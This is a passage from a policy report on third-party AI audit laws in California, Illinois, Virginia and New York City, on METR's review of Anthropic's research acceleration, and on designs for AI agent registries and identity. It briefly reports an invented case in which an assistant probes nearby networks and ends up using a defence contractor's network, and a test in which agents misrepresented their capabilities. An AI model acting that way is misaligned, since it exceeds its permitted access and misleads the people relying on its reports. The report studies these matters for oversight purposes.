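| California AB 1405 | Registers AI auditors and sets rules for them | 1 January 2029 | No |
| California SB 813 | Tells a state agency to set criteria for "independent verification organisations" | 1 January 2028 | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires yearly audits of the largest developers | 1 January 2028 | Yes |
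| Virginia HB 797 | Orders a study of verification bodies and possible licences | Report due 1 November 2026 | No |

### California's register of auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both California laws on 9 September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2029 to open an AI Auditor Registry. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, even for free.

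A covered audit is one that assesses the controls, processes or systems a company needs in order to comply with state law. An auditor who tested the billing firm's statement that a person approves every insurance claim would probably have to register only if some California law required those approvals. An auditor who measured how often the agent gets a bill wrong might not have to register.

To register, an auditor supplies its contact details, the California laws it audits under, any certifications, and a description of its services in up to 500 words. It must also submit its standard procedure, including the standards it applies and the basis for any claims it makes about accuracy, although it can redact trade secrets. The agency publishes all this with a registration number. The law does not require the agency to test an applicant's competence, and the agency's website must state that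 registration is not an endorsement. The insurer could therefore use the register to find out who an auditor is and how it says it works, but the agency would not have verified most of the entry.

Registered auditors have to follow several rules on independence and competence:

- **Outside interests:** an auditor may not audit a company if it has a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable fee for the audit does not count.
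- **Its own work:** it may not audit anything that it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the company.
- **Former employees:** it may not assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
- **Job offers:** nobody may seek or accept a job with the company while taking part in the audit.
- **Competence:** the people on the audit must have the necessary skills between them.

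An earlier draft would also have stopped auditors from joining the company for 12 months after an audit. Under the final law, an auditor can start negotiating for a job there the day after finishing. This is a weakness because the hope of a job could influence an audit even if nobody mentions it until afterwards.

The auditor's report must include the evidence for its results and any material gaps in the records or access the auditor had. In the email case described earlier, for example, the auditor would have to report the firm's lost server log. The report goes to the audited company, but AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it. The auditor must keep the report and its supporting documents for at least ten years.

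Anyone will be able to report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website. The agency may then investigate, and a violation is grounds for removing the auditor from the register and referring the case to the state's attorney general. Before removing an auditor, the agency must give it written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. Auditors may not punish their employees for reporting them.

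Licensed accountants also have to register under AB 1405, but they can satisfy its rules on independence and reports by following their profession's existing standards. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. This avoids giving accountants two overlapping sets of rules. It also means that whether an accountant knows enough about AI is judged under the profession's general rules on competence rather than AB 1405's.

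### What SB 813 requires of the state

An independent verification organisation, or IVO, is an auditor that the state has designated as having expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The final text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to do the following:

1. **Set the application requirements.** Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use.
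2. **Develop criteria for designation.** The agency must at least consider an applicant's ability to assess risks, its technical staff, its handling of conflicts of interest, and its independence from the companies it assesses. Those companies may pay an IVO at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result.
3. **Develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation.** These have to take account of false statements, conflicts of interest, poor documentation and lapses in cybersecurity, among other things.
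4. **Publish the requirements and criteria.** The agency must add a statement that it is not endorsing any AI system, and it must review the criteria regularly.

The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report their findings to the legislature. Once designated, an IVO must report every year on its methods and on any changes to its governance or funding that affect its independence.

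The law sets no date for designating the first IVO, and no developer has to hire one. An earlier draft would have given developers a strong reason to do so by making certification a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage. A later draft reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. In the final law, an audit that follows one of the standards identified under the law counts only as relevant evidence. This gives developers less reason to hire an IVO than the drafts did, but it also prevents a careless developer from escaping liability by finding a lenient one.

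### Auditors before standards

The California Chamber of Commerce objected that a register of auditors was premature because the audits had no agreed standards. Supporters see the two laws as complementary. Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that testified on the bills, describes SB 813 as the route to standards and AB 1405 as the source of the register in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The dates fit this account, since the agency's work under SB 813 is due a year before the register opens.

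The final version of SB 813 only partly answers the objection. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version would have created a commission to publish standards for the audits themselves, some covering legal compliance and more demanding ones covering safety. Under the final law, the agency instead sets criteria for choosing organisations, and working groups help it identify standards. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards, but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available."

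The Chamber is therefore probably right that two registered auditors could examine the same system by very different methods and reach different conclusions. AB 1405's author compares AI audits with financial audits, according to a California Legislature analysis. That comparison partly supports the Chamber, because financial auditors work to detailed common standards. Still, registered auditors will at least have to disclose which standards they use, and the state will be able to remove those who break the rules. Both measures seem worth having even before everyone agrees on a method.

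### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois requires audits but has no comparable register of auditors. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies this duty to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting their affiliates. The billing firm would fall far below both thresholds.

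Each of these developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which explains how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. From 2028, the developer must also hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it complied with this duty and related ones, such as publishing a report with each new model. This settles in advance which claims the auditor will check, as Zhao recommends for any audit. But the developer writes much of the framework itself, so a company with modest commitments could pass more easily than one with ambitious commitments.

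The developer chooses the auditor, who needs relevant competence but no licence. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor has a legal right to all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect trade secrets, but they could make it harder for the auditor to defend a disputed finding.

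The auditor's signed report must describe any material deviations from the requirements, assess the developer's internal controls, and disclose the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. The same redactions apply when the state's emergency management agency or attorney general asks for the report. The developer must keep the original and explain the redactions as far as it can without revealing what they protect.

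Only the attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). Even for the smallest company covered, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, so the threat of a published finding may matter more than the fine.

### Licences and official assessors elsewhere

As introduced, Virginia's HB 797 would have had the state's technology agency license verification organisations, according to VPAP's *Virginia Information Technologies Agency; artificial intelligence; independent verification organizations* (2026). The legislature turned the bill into a study. Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) requires the commission to examine whether risks can be measured, which standards exist and what a framework would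 cost. The commission needs to consider licences only if it recommends a framework. Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists the study's budget as $25,000.

Members of the US House of Representatives released a draft federal law in June 2026 that would require organisations that audit AI developers to hold a licence, according to Digital Policy Alert's *House of Representatives members released discussion draft* (2026). It is a discussion draft, so developers and auditors have no duties under it.

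In the European Union, national authorities approve "notified bodies", which check products such as medical devices and must be independent of the companies they assess. The AI Act extends their work to AI in many of these products. For most of the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, however, providers assess their own systems. The main exception is biometrics, where a provider that does not follow harmonised standards generally needs a notified body. Those standards have been delayed, which could give notified bodies more work than the Act's drafters expected.

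### What METR found at Anthropic

METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Their combined effort was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power for training, headcount and the use of AI.

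METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's AI models, mostly for analysing data. Those models therefore presumably helped to analyse Anthropic's own records. Sharing a component in this way would lower the audit's independence grade on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scales.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

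| Calculation | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range from alternative ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate that includes models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but said this was very uncertain.

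The access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

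Although 1.97 is less than two, a reader of the public report would probably have imagined a wider margin and would not have known about the company's doubts. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

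METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's February risk report in May, finding that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey about the use of Anthropic's models, which METR considered weak evidence because of the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill can evidently still publish unwelcome findings, at least when the company has agreed to let it.

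### What readers can check

The terms of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR reports that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it did so because the information could accelerate other developers.

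METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers can see which parts of the argument rest on redacted evidence, but they cannot check whether METR interpreted that evidence correctly. This limit is significant because METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. If Anthropic allowed it, the most useful next step would be for another evaluator with the same access to check METR's interpretation.

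From 2028, an auditor in Illinois will have a legal right to compare a developer's public and private reports. The Illinois act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the annual audit covers compliance with this rule. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt, so the auditor might still have to decide whether a phrase such as "not yet by a factor of 2" was reasonable. The public would again see only a redacted report.

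### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also need a company's employees to speak to them freely. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to an Associated Press report that month, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

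The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

An outsider would need to see the messages and policies in question to decide between these accounts. Both could be partly right, since an employee could break a confidentiality rule while doing legitimate work with an evaluator. Either way, other employees may now be more cautious about what they tell evaluators. Companies and evaluators could reduce this problem by agreeing in writing, before an assessment starts, what staff may share and with whom. AB 1405 would not have helped here, because it protects employees who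 report an auditor, not a developer's employees who talk to one. Other whistleblower laws might apply.

### New York City's experience with required audits

New York City's audit requirement for some AI systems has been in effect longer than any of these laws. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that employers use to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. An independent auditor must have tested the software for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the software.

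The law requires the auditor to calculate impact ratios. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75. The auditor makes similar comparisons by race and ethnicity. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues report that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

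The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Employers make that judgement themselves and do not have to publish it. An outsider who finds no audit therefore usually cannot tell whether the employer was exempt or in breach, so compliance is, in Zhao's terms, undecidable.

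The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. These were not proven violations, but the difference suggests the department's review was not very thorough.

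The department also relied heavily on complaints and received only two between July 2023 and June 2025. Few people may have complained because rejected candidates have little way of knowing that software played a part, especially if the employer never sent the notice. Some complaints may also have been misdirected. When the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, 75% did not reach the right department.

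California may have the same problem, because under AB 1405 its agency investigates auditors after receiving a report of misconduct. Few people outside the audited company will have read the audit, so few will be able to report problems with it. Illinois has avoided some of New York's problems by requiring developers to publish the auditor's report and by basing the audit requirement on computing power and revenue. Anyone who knows those figures for a developer can tell if a required report is missing.

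## What does a registry entry identify?

An audit covers a particular system, so the insurer needs to know whether the agent that filed the $4,100 claim is that system. A registry can help only if it is clear what each entry identifies, and with software it often isn't. At the end of a busy month, the billing agent might start 17 copies of itself, get help from another company's model, and shut down all the copies a few minutes later. A registry could reasonably count this as one agent, 18 or 19.

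### The counting problem

*How to Count AIs* illustrates the problem with an invented case set in 2030. A user asks an AI assistant to speed up a slow home internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults a second company's model, and sends out small open-source agents to probe nearby networks. Three months later, FBI agents visit because the home has been using a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection to that network.

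Several features of AI agents make them hard to count:

- **Copying:** two copies start out identical but may then receive different instructions and memories, and neither is obviously the original.
- **Gradual replacement:** an operator can change the model, the instructions and the memory one at a time until nothing of the first agent remains.
- **Short lives:** an agent may exist for a single task and be gone before anyone complains.
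- **Mixed teams:** agents built on different companies' models can work together so closely that they act as one.

The paper distinguishes "thin" identity, which connects an action to the person responsible for it, from "thick" identity, which tells agents apart by their goals. It argues that the law will need both. Owners cannot supervise everything their agents do, so penalties should also make it harder for a misbehaving agent to achieve its goals.

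That works only if the penalty reaches the right agent. In the paper's example, Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Anna always gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as either succeeds, Anna will gladly confess to what Betty did. The law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second, because their goals differ. With AI agents, nobody can reliably read those goals from the model's weights. But the insurer mostly needs thin identity, because it wants to know who will repay a false claim.

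### Companies run by AI agents

The paper's solution is the "A-corp" (algorithmic corporation), a legal entity that people would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued, and its owners would have to disclose their identities. One agent would hold a secret key giving it full authority over the A-corp and could issue tokens with narrower powers. Besides the public keys described earlier, the national registry could list limits on each agent's authority, such as a maximum of $10,000 per transaction or an expiry date.

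A-corps handle copying well. The managing agent could give each of its 17 copies a token for claims of up to $5,000 from one hospital department. The insurer would check the token and wouldn't need to decide how many agents there were. If a copy filed a false claim, the A-corp would be responsible, and the insurer could sue the A-corp even after the copy was gone. The weak point is the A-corp's full key, which would be very dangerous if stolen because the law would treat whatever an AI agent did with it as the A-corp's own act.

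Shared control, where two agents with different goals both hold full authority, is a harder case. According to the paper, this should be rare, because an agent that gave a rival such authority could lose the money and computing power it needs for its own goals. A-corps that chose badly would go bankrupt, and the survivors would tend to behave like single agents with consistent goals.

This is a prediction from economics, and nobody has tested it on a real A-corp. The paper concedes that an agent may misjudge other agents' goals, or even its own. Bankruptcy is also a costly way to remove badly run A-corps, because the insurer might be one of the unpaid creditors. Owners would normally lose only what they had invested, although courts could make them pay more if they had committed fraud or given the A-corp too little money. Even if the A-corp were solvent, that would not show whether its owner,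 the hospital or the model's developer had caused a billing error.

According to the paper, voluntary registration would probably not be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle, for example, could not have asked for its credentials beforehand. The paper therefore proposes that the law eventually require A-corps for agents that deal with the public, and require businesses to check them.

### What an identifier can be attached to

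Other designs need no new kind of company. They attach an agent's identifier to something that already exists or that anyone can create.

| Attached to | What a check can prove | What is only asserted | What an impostor would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet domain (Agent Name Service) | The agent has the key certified for that domain | Which version is running | The agent's key or control of the domain; a similar-looking domain might fool a careless customer |
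| Organisation (vLEI) | A named organisation authorised the agent | Which model is running and how well it works | The organisation's or agent's key, or a false credential from a deceived issuer |
| Hardware (Drake) | The agent controls the same identity as before; at the top levels, a registrar has tied it to a physical device | Who operates the agent and which model it uses | The device, or control of the computer that uses it |
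| Blockchain entry (ERC-8004) | Which account controls the entry | Nearly everything in the agent's description | The account's key to take over an entry, but only a transaction fee to create one in the hospital's name |
| Hash of a description (AgentHub) | Nobody has changed the description | Whether the running agent matches it | A copy of the public description, unless the customer also checks a key or the agent's address |

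### Domain names

Agent Name Service (ANS) gives each version of an agent a name based on an internet domain. Under the pattern shown on the project's site, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, version 4.2.0 of the billing agent might be named ans://v4.2.0.billing.example.com. The published specifications are still drafts.

*Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Huang, Habler and Sheriff, 2026) describes how a registration authority registers an agent. The authority first has the applicant prove control of the domain. It then issues one certificate for the web address and another for the specific version of the agent, and records the registration in a transparency log. A relying party can check only the certificates (the "Bronze" level), also compare them with signed records for the domain ("Silver"), or check the log as well ("Gold").

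Control of a domain is weak evidence of its owner's identity. A fraudster could buy a domain that resembles the hospital's, register an agent there and pass even the Gold checks. In the original design, *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025), the registration authority also validated the legal entity behind the agent. The summary of the 2026 draft mentions only the domain check.

In ANS, the registry that GoDaddy's *Building trust at internet scale* describes, even a minor change of version number requires a new name. The old version's certificate is immediately revoked, and the log keeps a permanent record of the change.

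### Organisations

The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a code that identifies a company or other organisation in financial and regulatory records. The verifiable LEI (vLEI) is a digital credential based on that code. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) authorises issuers, which check an organisation and its representatives before giving the organisation a credential. The organisation can then issue credentials to people or systems that act for it. A relying party checks a credential by following the signatures back to GLEIF and confirming that no issuer has revoked any credential in the chain.

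In *Why AI Agents Need Verifiable Organizational Identity*, GLEIF's chief executive, Kech (2026), describes Agent-Anchor, a prototype entered in a GLEIF hackathon. Agent-Anchor lets a customer check during a phone call whether a voice agent comes from the company it names. The prototype shows that such a check is possible, but not how well it would withstand fraud.

The insurer would have to check who issued the agent's credential. A credential from the billing firm would show that the agent belongs to that firm, while one from the hospital would show that the hospital had authorised it. Neither would identify the model. Kech treats identifying the model as a separate research problem and says the solutions are not yet in production.

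### Hardware

A fraudster with only software keys can create a thousand identities for almost nothing. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, October 2026), an Internet-Draft, proposes to make this expensive by allowing each security chip or physical security token to support only one identity, ever.

To enrol an agent at the top level, a registrar checks the manufacturer's certificate for a TPM, a security chip found in many computers. It then sends the chip a fresh challenge, and the response shows that the chip created the agent's signing key. The registry rejects a chip that already belongs to another identity. Otherwise it issues a permanent identifier of 20 random consonants. Without vowels, the identifiers can't spell words, so nobody has a reason to register thousands and keep the attractive ones.

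When the agent contacts the insurer, it presents a short-lived token from its registrar and signs the request with its key. The insurer looks up which registrar is currently responsible for the agent, then checks the token and the signature. Agents without suitable hardware can enrol at lower levels, but those levels do not limit how many identities one person can create.

The price of hardware would deter a spammer who needs thousands of identities much more than a fraudster who needs one. Security tokens often sell for tens of dollars, which is little compared with a $4,100 claim. The scheme also depends on honest registrars. The registry can detect a chip registered twice, but Drake acknowledges that it cannot by itself detect a registrar that invents chips.

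Drake assigns the identity to an accountable actor rather than to each running copy. All 17 copies of the billing agent could therefore share a chip if they ran on the same computer. A copy moved to another computer could not take the chip's key with it, but malware on the original computer could use the key without extracting it.

No registrar or governing body can revoke an identity. The agent, or in practice whoever controls its key, can retire it. A governing body can stop a registrar from vouching for agents, but this affects all of that registrar's agents, and they can then move to another registrar. The draft leaves it to relying parties to refuse agents they distrust, and a permanent identifier helps them keep track of those agents.

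The registry's record contains no contact details for the operator, so the insurer could not use it to find out whom to sue. The test registrar is also still in beta and has not adopted the draft's newest method of tying a key to a chip, which has run only in a proof of concept on four chips.

### Blockchain entries

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains. *TessIndex* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) explains that the standard has separate registries for identity, reputation and validation. To register an agent, its owner creates a blockchain token that points to a file describing the agent. Anyone can then see which account controls the token and when it was transferred.

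No central registrar can revoke the entry. The owner can point it to a different file or transfer it to someone else. A buyer could therefore acquire an agent's good ratings and then run different software under the same entry. If the file is at an ordinary web address, the owner can also edit it without changing anything on the blockchain.

TessIndex stores the details of an entry on ordinary servers and hashes of those details on a blockchain, so a relying party can detect an edit. The original details may still be wrong, however. Goenka and colleagues point out that claims about what agents can do are often self-declared.

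### Hashes of descriptions

*AgentHub* identifies each version of an agent by a hash of its manifest, a structured description of the agent's capabilities, permissions, web addresses and software dependencies. When a developer publishes a manifest, the registry checks its format and stores it permanently under its hash. Anyone who downloads the manifest can recompute the hash. If someone revokes a version, the registry records the time and the reason, and stops returning that version when software looks up which one to use.

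Test results are stored separately, and each set is tied to one version and one manifest hash. This helps prevent a developer from presenting last year's results as evidence about this year's version. Each set includes the method, inputs and outputs so that others can repeat the test.

The developers also tried interviewing agents about their abilities. They ran eight agents and wrote 24 requests, each with one best match. A text search of the agents' descriptions ranked the best match first for 83.3% of requests. Adding interviews reduced this to an average of 73.6% and raised the waiting time from 0.57 seconds to 101 seconds. The drop in accuracy was only two or three requests, and the best match appeared in the top three slightly more often with interviews. But the developers found that agents misrepresented their capabilities, so a registrar should not treat an agent's own account as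 verification.

### When the model changes after the audit

Suppose an auditor tests version 4.2 of the billing agent and, on 1 June, signs a credential valid for a year. On 11 June the billing firm switches the agent to a cheaper model but still calls it 4.2. The auditor's signature is still valid, and the agent the auditor tested did pass, but the insurer would be wrong to assume that the same agent is now filing claims.

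If the firm reports the change, some designs make it visible:

| Design | What happens when the firm reports the new model |
|---|---|
| A-corp | The owner and keys stay the same, so nothing need change |
| Agent Name Service | The new version gets a new name, and the old version's certificate is revoked |
| vLEI | The same organisation is still responsible, so nothing need change |
| Drake | The identifier stays the same, because it is meant to outlast changes of software |
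| ERC-8004 | The owner can update the description, but the agent keeps its identifier |
| AgentHub | A new manifest gets a new hash, and the audit results stay with the old one |

If the firm doesn't report the change, none of these designs reveals it by itself. The project page *ans registry* describes the ANS certificate as a record of which code is running. But the *ANS v2* draft relies on the company hosting the agent to start a new registration when the code changes. A separate monitor compares the live internet with the registration authority's records, but it cannot revoke a certificate. It would probably not detect a different model behind the same web address.

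Sometimes even an honest firm cannot report the change. If the billing firm rents its model from a developer, the developer may update the model without changing its name. The manifest and its hash would then stay the same.

To detect an unreported change, the insurer could require a fresh remote attestation showing that the hashes of the model, instructions and tools match those in the auditor's credential. If this is too expensive or the developer will not cooperate, a shorter expiry date limits how long the insurer could rely on an outdated audit. In the example, a 30-day credential would cut that period from almost a year to about 20 days, although the auditor would have to repeat some of the work every month.

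If every small change invalidated an audit, a firm would have a reason to delay or not report a security fix that turned version 4.2.0 into 4.2.1. The auditor could instead list the changes that would undermine its conclusion, in line with Brundage and colleagues' proposal that findings should lapse when their key assumptions fail. The list would normally include a new model, but not a corrected spelling mistake in an error message.

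### What a useful entry contains

An agent needs a permanent identifier, so that customers can follow its history, and a version identifier that changes when the system does. ANS and AgentHub are strong on versions, while Drake's design is strong on permanence. A useful entry would combine the two and add several other fields:

| Field | Example | What a registrar can check | What it cannot check from the entry |
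|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier and public key | agent-20417 and its key | The identifier is unique, and the agent can sign with the matching secret key | How many copies share the key |
| Responsible party | The billing firm's legal name and LEI | The firm exists, and someone with authority approved the entry | Whether the firm could pay for a serious mistake |
| Version | 4.2.0, with hashes of the model, instructions and tools | The hashes match the files supplied | Whether the running agent uses those files |
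| Audit reference | The auditor's name, the claims and version tested, the dates covered and the expiry date | The auditor signed the report, and the version matches | Whether the auditor's conclusion is right |
| Status | Active, suspended or revoked, with the date and reason | Whether anyone authorised to suspend or revoke the entry has done so | Whether a revoked agent has stopped running |
| Incident contact | A phone number and email address that staff monitor at all hours | Someone answers a test message | Whether that person can stop the agent |

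The audit reference should state the exact claim the auditor tested. An insurer worried about overcharging could then see, for example, that the auditor had tested the approvals but not the amounts.

A single registry does not have to hold all these fields. Drake deliberately keeps audits, capabilities and operator details out of the central record and lets other services attach them to the permanent identifier. This keeps the record small and stable, but the insurer has to find those services and decide whether to trust each one.

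A registrar also has to repeat its checks, because staff leave, companies close and audits expire. The incident contact is probably the easiest field to keep accurate. The registrar could send a test message every three months and mark the entry as suspended if nobody replies within a day.

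## How could separate registries rely on each other's entries?

Suppose the insurer uses registry B, but the billing agent has an entry only in registry A. The agent could join every registry, but each would then repeat the same checks. The registries could instead rely on each other's entries, but separate agreements between every pair soon become unmanageable, since 10 registries would need 45 and 100 would need 4,950. If all 100 accept the same third party, they need only 100 agreements.

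A shared data format is not enough. B could read A's entry perfectly and still have no reason to believe it. To rely on the entry, B also needs:

- unique names, because both registries may have an agent-20417;
- a way to find the registry responsible for a name;
- a trust anchor, from which it can check A's public key;
- comparable levels of checking, so that B knows whether A confirmed the operator's legal identity or only its control of a web domain;
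- prompt news when A revokes an entry;
- a rule for conflicts, such as when A lists an agent as active and a third registry lists it as revoked.

The Internet-Draft *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026) covers part of this list. It would require each group of agents under common rules to define its trust anchors, the credentials and assurance levels it accepts, its procedures for issuing and revoking credentials, and the audit evidence it needs. The draft leaves naming and discovery to other standards, and it expired in September 2026.

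### One root for every agent

For a relying party, the simplest design is a single registry that signs everything. In *InterSAGE*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose a Global Agent Registry that issues each agent an identity card containing the agent's identifier, its public key and the widest permissions it may ever have. Before signing, the registry checks the developer's enrolment, the hash of the code and the operator's login, and records where the agent will run. The insurer would need only the registry's public key to check any agent's card.

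The design also handles copies well. If the billing agent delegates work to 17 helpers, each gets a card with permissions no wider than the billing agent's own, and revoking the billing agent's card also revokes theirs.

The weakness is the root key, because a thief who obtained it could sign cards that named false operators, and every relying party would accept them. Governments and companies that distrust each other would also have to agree on who holds the key. Zou and colleagues allow for a federated version of the registry, but its members would face most of the problems listed above. They call their work a positioning paper and leave performance tests and deployment experience to later publications.

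### Tiers like the domain name system

The domain name system finds a website by querying a series of servers, each responsible for part of the name. Zhang, Yao and colleagues, who work mainly at China's internet registry and Alibaba Cloud, apply this idea to agents in *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026). In their design, the root lists trusted registries but not agents. The registries check and list agents, and "resolvers" copy the registries' data and answer searches.

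Each agent's name ends with the name of its registry. For example, if the owner of abc.com registers an agent with atiagent.cn, the agent becomes abc.com.atiagent.cn. Two registries therefore cannot issue the same name, and each name shows which registry is responsible for it. If a registry is compromised, the root signals resolvers to stop trusting it.

A prototype answered search requests in 25 milliseconds on average and handled more than 29,000 a second, so speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Getting many countries to accept one root will probably be harder.

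The system in the *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* has similar tiers and also limits what each search service may show. A service with authority over manufacturing agents cannot list medical agents just because it has their data. All the system's registrars and search services answer to one root, and the white paper leaves links to systems with other roots for later. It acknowledges that someone who captured the system's governing body could produce false evidence that passed every check.

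### Chains of signed statements

*OpenID Federation 1.0* (Hedberg, Jones and colleagues, 2026) works without a single global root. A trust anchor signs statements about its members, and those members can sign statements about their own members. An organisation can belong to several federations, and two organisations can check each other if they share at least one trust anchor.

In the standard's example, a wiki for the physics project LIGO needs to check a login service at Umeå University in Sweden. The university vouches for its login service, the Swedish academic federation vouches for the university, and an international federation called eduGAIN vouches for the Swedish one. An anchor can limit how long such chains can be, and which names and types of participant a member may vouch for.

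The standard also defines "trust marks", which are signed statements that a participant meets certain requirements. An audit result could take this form. The issuer of a trust mark must itself belong to the federation.

OpenID Federation was designed for logins, but *Identity Management for Agentic AI* names it as a candidate for linking AI agents across organisations. Hedberg, Jones and colleagues made this easier in May 2026 with *OpenID Federation 1.1*, which separates the general rules from those specific to logins. Implementers had asked for the split, according to the blog *self issued*.

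### Pointers and searches

The NANDA Index, a project based at MIT, stores pointers instead of full entries, so a registry can keep control of its own entries and have NANDA point to them. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* describes signed records of at most 120 bytes that point to an agent's details elsewhere. The signature takes 64 bytes, so the web addresses in a record have to be very short. A relying party looks up the record and then fetches the details, which contain signed credentials.

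Since pointers rarely change, relying parties can store copies of them. But a pointer only shows the insurer where to look, so the insurer still has to decide whether to trust whoever signed the credentials.

The European Union has a similar arrangement for digital identity. According to *The Infrastructure of Trust*, part of the documentation for Italy's digital wallet, the European Commission keeps a "List of Trusted Lists", which shows where to find each country's list of approved providers and the keys used to sign it.

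Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) is a way to search many catalogues. *ARD Specification* (Bu, Guha and Smith, 2026) proposes that publishers describe an agent once, on their own web domain, for search services to index. In one mode, a catalogue refers the searcher to other catalogues. This would help a hospital find a billing agent more than it would help the insurer check one.

| Design | How the insurer finds the responsible registry | What it must already trust |
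|---|---|---|
| InterSAGE | One global registry signs every card | That registry's key |
| Zhang and colleagues | From the end of the agent's name | The root |
| OpenID Federation | The agent's own statement names the body above it | An anchor it shares with the agent |
| NANDA | Through a pointer in the index | The index and the signers of the agent's credentials |
| ARD | By search or referral | The catalogue and the publisher |

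### Checking an agent from another registry

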